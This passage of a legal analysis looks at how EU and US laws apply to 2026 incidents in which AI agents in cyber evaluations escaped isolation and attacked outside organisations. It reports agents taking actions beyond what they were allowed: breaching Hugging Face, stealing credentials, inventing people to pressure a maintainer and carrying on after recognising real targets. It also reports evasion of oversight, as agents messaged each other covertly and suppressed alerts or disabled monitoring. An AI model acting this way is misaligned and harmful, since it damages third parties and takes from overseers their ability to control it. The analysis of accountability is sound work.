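In case A, the AI Act requires the laboratory to test its model against attacks if the model carries systemic risk, even when a start-up sells the agent. The theft of one customer's passwords would probably not count as a serious incident. If the same planted instructions worked on thousands of agents, the AI Office could evaluate the model and request better safeguards.

In case B, a laboratory that follows the Code should have looked for the tendency behind the deletion, because the Code requires it to consider departures from users' intentions as a source of risk. This applies even without an attacker, so the laboratory's duty does not depend on the meaning of "vulnerability". But the laboratory has to act only if the tendency contributes to a systemic risk, and it can reasonably say that a few lost files do not. The customer gets no compensation under the AI Act or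 either state law.

In case C, the AI Act applies if the laboratory had already put the model into service in the EU, and perhaps also if it later releases the model there. A signatory of the Code would then have five days to report the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the model was still in testing, the laboratory has a good argument that it did not have to report the break-in.

If the laboratory is a large developer, SB 53 covers its internal use of the model, even if the model is never released. The laboratory must have assessed the risk that its model would get around oversight, and it breaks the law if it ignored its own framework. It must report the escape if the model deceived staff to get out and thereby showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model simply used an open network connection and nobody was hurt, SB 53 probably requires no report.

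## What could each law do about the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026?

Between 19 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates frontier models, each discovered that AI agents in its tests had attacked outsiders. The attacks resemble case C but differ in ways that affect how several of the laws apply.

### What happened

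OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's tests of how well several models could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, but from May some of them found ways to leave each other messages and get online. In July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They gained administrator-level access to parts of those systems and took credentials and some private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also copied private test data into a public dataset.

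Most of the agents already had the answers, but they continued the attack because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them. The attack therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents noted that the plan was unauthorised and refused to take part.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI says it found the agents through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. But California's attorney general later said in a lawsuit that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The attorney general also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, and that it has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their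 systems.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. An outside evaluator, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

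AISI had deliberately given the agents in its test internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI ended the test within about an hour of discovering this and found no resulting harm.

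OpenAI blames the incident on both misalignment and missing safeguards, and calls it a "warning shot". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure. That description fits its newest model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, since that model recognised a real system in all four of its runs and carried on. The AISI case is even harder to attribute to confusion. In October, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling Mythos 5 the target was real and unrelated to the test did not make attacks less frequent.

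### The Cyber Resilience Act

The attacks happened before the CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September, so the CRA did not cover them. If they happened today, the unreleased OpenAI model would still not be a product. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could each be part of one if the developer supplies an installed app that depends on the model. This applies to Mythos 5 even though Anthropic offers it only by invitation, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes, because a company can supply a product without offering it to everyone.

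Even then, nobody had exploited a flaw in OpenAI's or Anthropic's product. OpenAI might have had to report a severe incident instead, since its agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached stored secrets there. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products, but the duty also covers incidents that could have put malicious code into a product. Whether OpenAI had to report would therefore depend on what those secrets gave access to.

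The agents also used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that it had told the maker about them. Because OpenAI also explained to the maker that no human attacker was involved, the maker could argue that there was no "malicious actor" and so nothing to report under the CRA. Lawmakers could solve this by making the reporting duty depend on unauthorised exploitation, regardless of who or what carries it out.

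Laws on products may not cover the flaws in Hugging Face's own platform, because an online platform is normally a service. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude mostly exploited lapses such as weak passwords, which are usually the fault of whoever runs the system, not of a software maker.

### The NIS2 Directive

NIS2 already applied in July. Hugging Face is probably a cloud provider with users in the EU, and the intruders had enough access to disrupt its service severely, so it would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, even if it did not know who or what the intruders were.

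Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not report them. For any victims that NIS2 covers, the reporting deadline started only when Anthropic contacted them, which may have been three months after the intrusion. NIS2 did not require Anthropic to contact them.

The lab's own duties are wider than case C suggested, because OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI. The attack very likely cost more than the €500,000 threshold for a reportable incident, since the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, paused some training and describes the cost as significant. Anthropic has a better argument that it had nothing to report, because its tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems.

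An authority could also examine how OpenAI handled the warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. NIS2 requires companies to have working procedures for handling incidents, so an authority could find a violation of this duty without deciding whether the model was misaligned. It would first have to show that NIS2 applies to the company that ran the research cluster, which may not be the company that sells the service in Europe. No NIS2 measure against either developer appears to be public.

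### Consumer safety and product liability

The GPSR does not help, because the victims were not consumers using a product and nobody's health suffered. The PLD came too late to cover these incidents, and most of the victims are organisations, which cannot claim under it. Some individuals may also have been affected, since California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Those people would have no claim even under the new rules, which compensate for destroyed data but not leaked data.

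### Suing the developer

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence and would have unusually good evidence, much of it published by OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges that it missed early signals and that it ran these tests without the monitors it used on many other internal runs.

Causation is harder to prove than it looks. OpenAI found afterwards that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. However, about 700 agents took part, according to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If each agent had a 10% chance of attacking an outsider (an invented figure), the safer setup might have cut this to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the 700 would still have attacked would then be just over 50%, assuming they acted independently. A claimant who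 has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the breach could therefore narrowly lose.

The monitors are a stronger basis for the claim. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its lawyers could answer that OpenAI improved the system with hindsight.

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The two companies have worked together on the investigation, and OpenAI has given Hugging Face access to a programme for cyber defenders. Because its business is hosting AI models, Hugging Face may also be reluctant to sue a leading developer. Liability does little to deter a developer if those most likely to sue would rather stay on good terms with it.

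Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September because Hugging Face had not sued. The suit relies on the state's computer crime law, which forbids a person to "knowingly" access a system without permission or cause someone else to do so. Knowledge is the weak point of the claim, because OpenAI staff wanted the agents to attack a test target, not Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The company did restart the tests in early July after finding that agents had disrupted its systems, but that does not by itself show it knew they would break into another company.

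LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law removes that defence but does not establish the missing knowledge. It also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and nobody hacked LASST. The nonprofit says it was injured because it had to divert dozens of hours of staff time to briefing people about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as grounds for a similar suit in 2023, so the argument has some chance. LASST is seeking a court order, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

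### The American states

State officials moved faster than private claimants. On 3 August, 15 states sent OpenAI a letter, which had no legal force of its own, demanding that it stop the tests until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a binding demand for documents, under the state's consumer protection law. On 28 September, Florida asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

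California sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither claim requires that OpenAI ever sold the model. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. It also cites a more recent disclosure that in October OpenAI found agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

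The state wants fines of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits and an order changing how OpenAI works. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI allegedly misled as a violation. The order matters much more for safety than the fines do, because it could set conditions for future tests.

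### When an outside evaluator runs the test

In negligence law, each company is liable for its own carelessness, so the victims of Anthropic's agents could sue both Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the internet connection or watched the logs more closely. The contract between the two companies may determine which of them finally pays, but it does not bind the victims. A developer covered by NIS2 must also manage the security risks that its suppliers create, so it cannot avoid its security duties by hiring an evaluator.

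AISI would be the more natural defendant for its own test. It chose to allow internet access, had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. But a claimant would need to have suffered a loss, and AISI found none. NIS2 does not apply in Britain. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on their developers, not on evaluators, so if Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 in the EU, it has to address what AISI found.

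Criminal hacking laws fit none of the three organisations well. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, applies only if someone intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. This is probably fortunate for evaluators, who might otherwise stop running realistic tests. Victims would be safer if the developer stayed liable alongside the evaluator, because a lab would then gain nothing by moving its most dangerous tests to a small contractor that could not pay for the damage.

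### The EU proceedings

The European Commission has confirmed very little. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's panel of scientific advisers that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin reports. She mentioned the requests again in Dublin five days later without naming the companies. In December a spokesperson named OpenAI and Anthropic, saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

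Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. They also said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can enforce the EU AI Act in these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the arguments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission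 official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the stronger argument about the unreleased OpenAI model, because an accidental escape is hard to describe as a release or a first use. The virus comparison is a good reason for lawmakers to cover such escapes, but it does not show that they already have.

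The argument is much weaker for models already on sale. The exemption should not protect tests of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released it, or tests of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic first supplied them in the EU. The developers could reply that they tested versions without the usual safeguards, which no customer could buy. But the Act's duties apply to the model, and removing a filter around a model does not make it a different one. Some of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could take a similar route and treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In a case against OpenAI, the Commission would then have to rely mainly on the model that played the smaller part in the attack.

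Timing is another problem, because all the known attacks in these three cases took place before 2 August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The developers' duties took effect earlier, but a company could object to a fine for conduct that nobody could punish at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case against any failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the developer had not corrected.

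### Which law gave an authority a usable lever

The table counts from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days later | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 states | 3 August | 13 | None |
| Alabama's subpoena | Announced 24 August | 34 | Binding demand for documents |
| Florida's request for an injunction | 28 September | 69 | Only if the court agrees |
| EU requests for information | Confirmed by 9 October | 80 | Formal demand under the AI Act |
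| California's suit | 16 November | 118 | Only if the court agrees |

American consumer protection law, which is among the most general laws, was the first to give an authority binding power in these cases. It could be used because it depends on whether a company misled or endangered the public, not on whether a model was on the market. But a subpoena's usefulness depends on the reply. California issued one in September, and its complaint says that OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

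A formal demand under the AI Act took more than twice as long, but if the Act applies, the AI Office can follow up by examining the models themselves. NIS2 could have given a European authority grounds to inspect OpenAI's systems in July, but nobody seems to have used it.

None of these laws stopped an attack. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, Anthropic halted its own on 23 July and AISI did so on 28 July, all before any authority had acted. By late August OpenAI was slowly restarting some of its research under new controls it had designed itself, and no authority had ordered it to meet any conditions.
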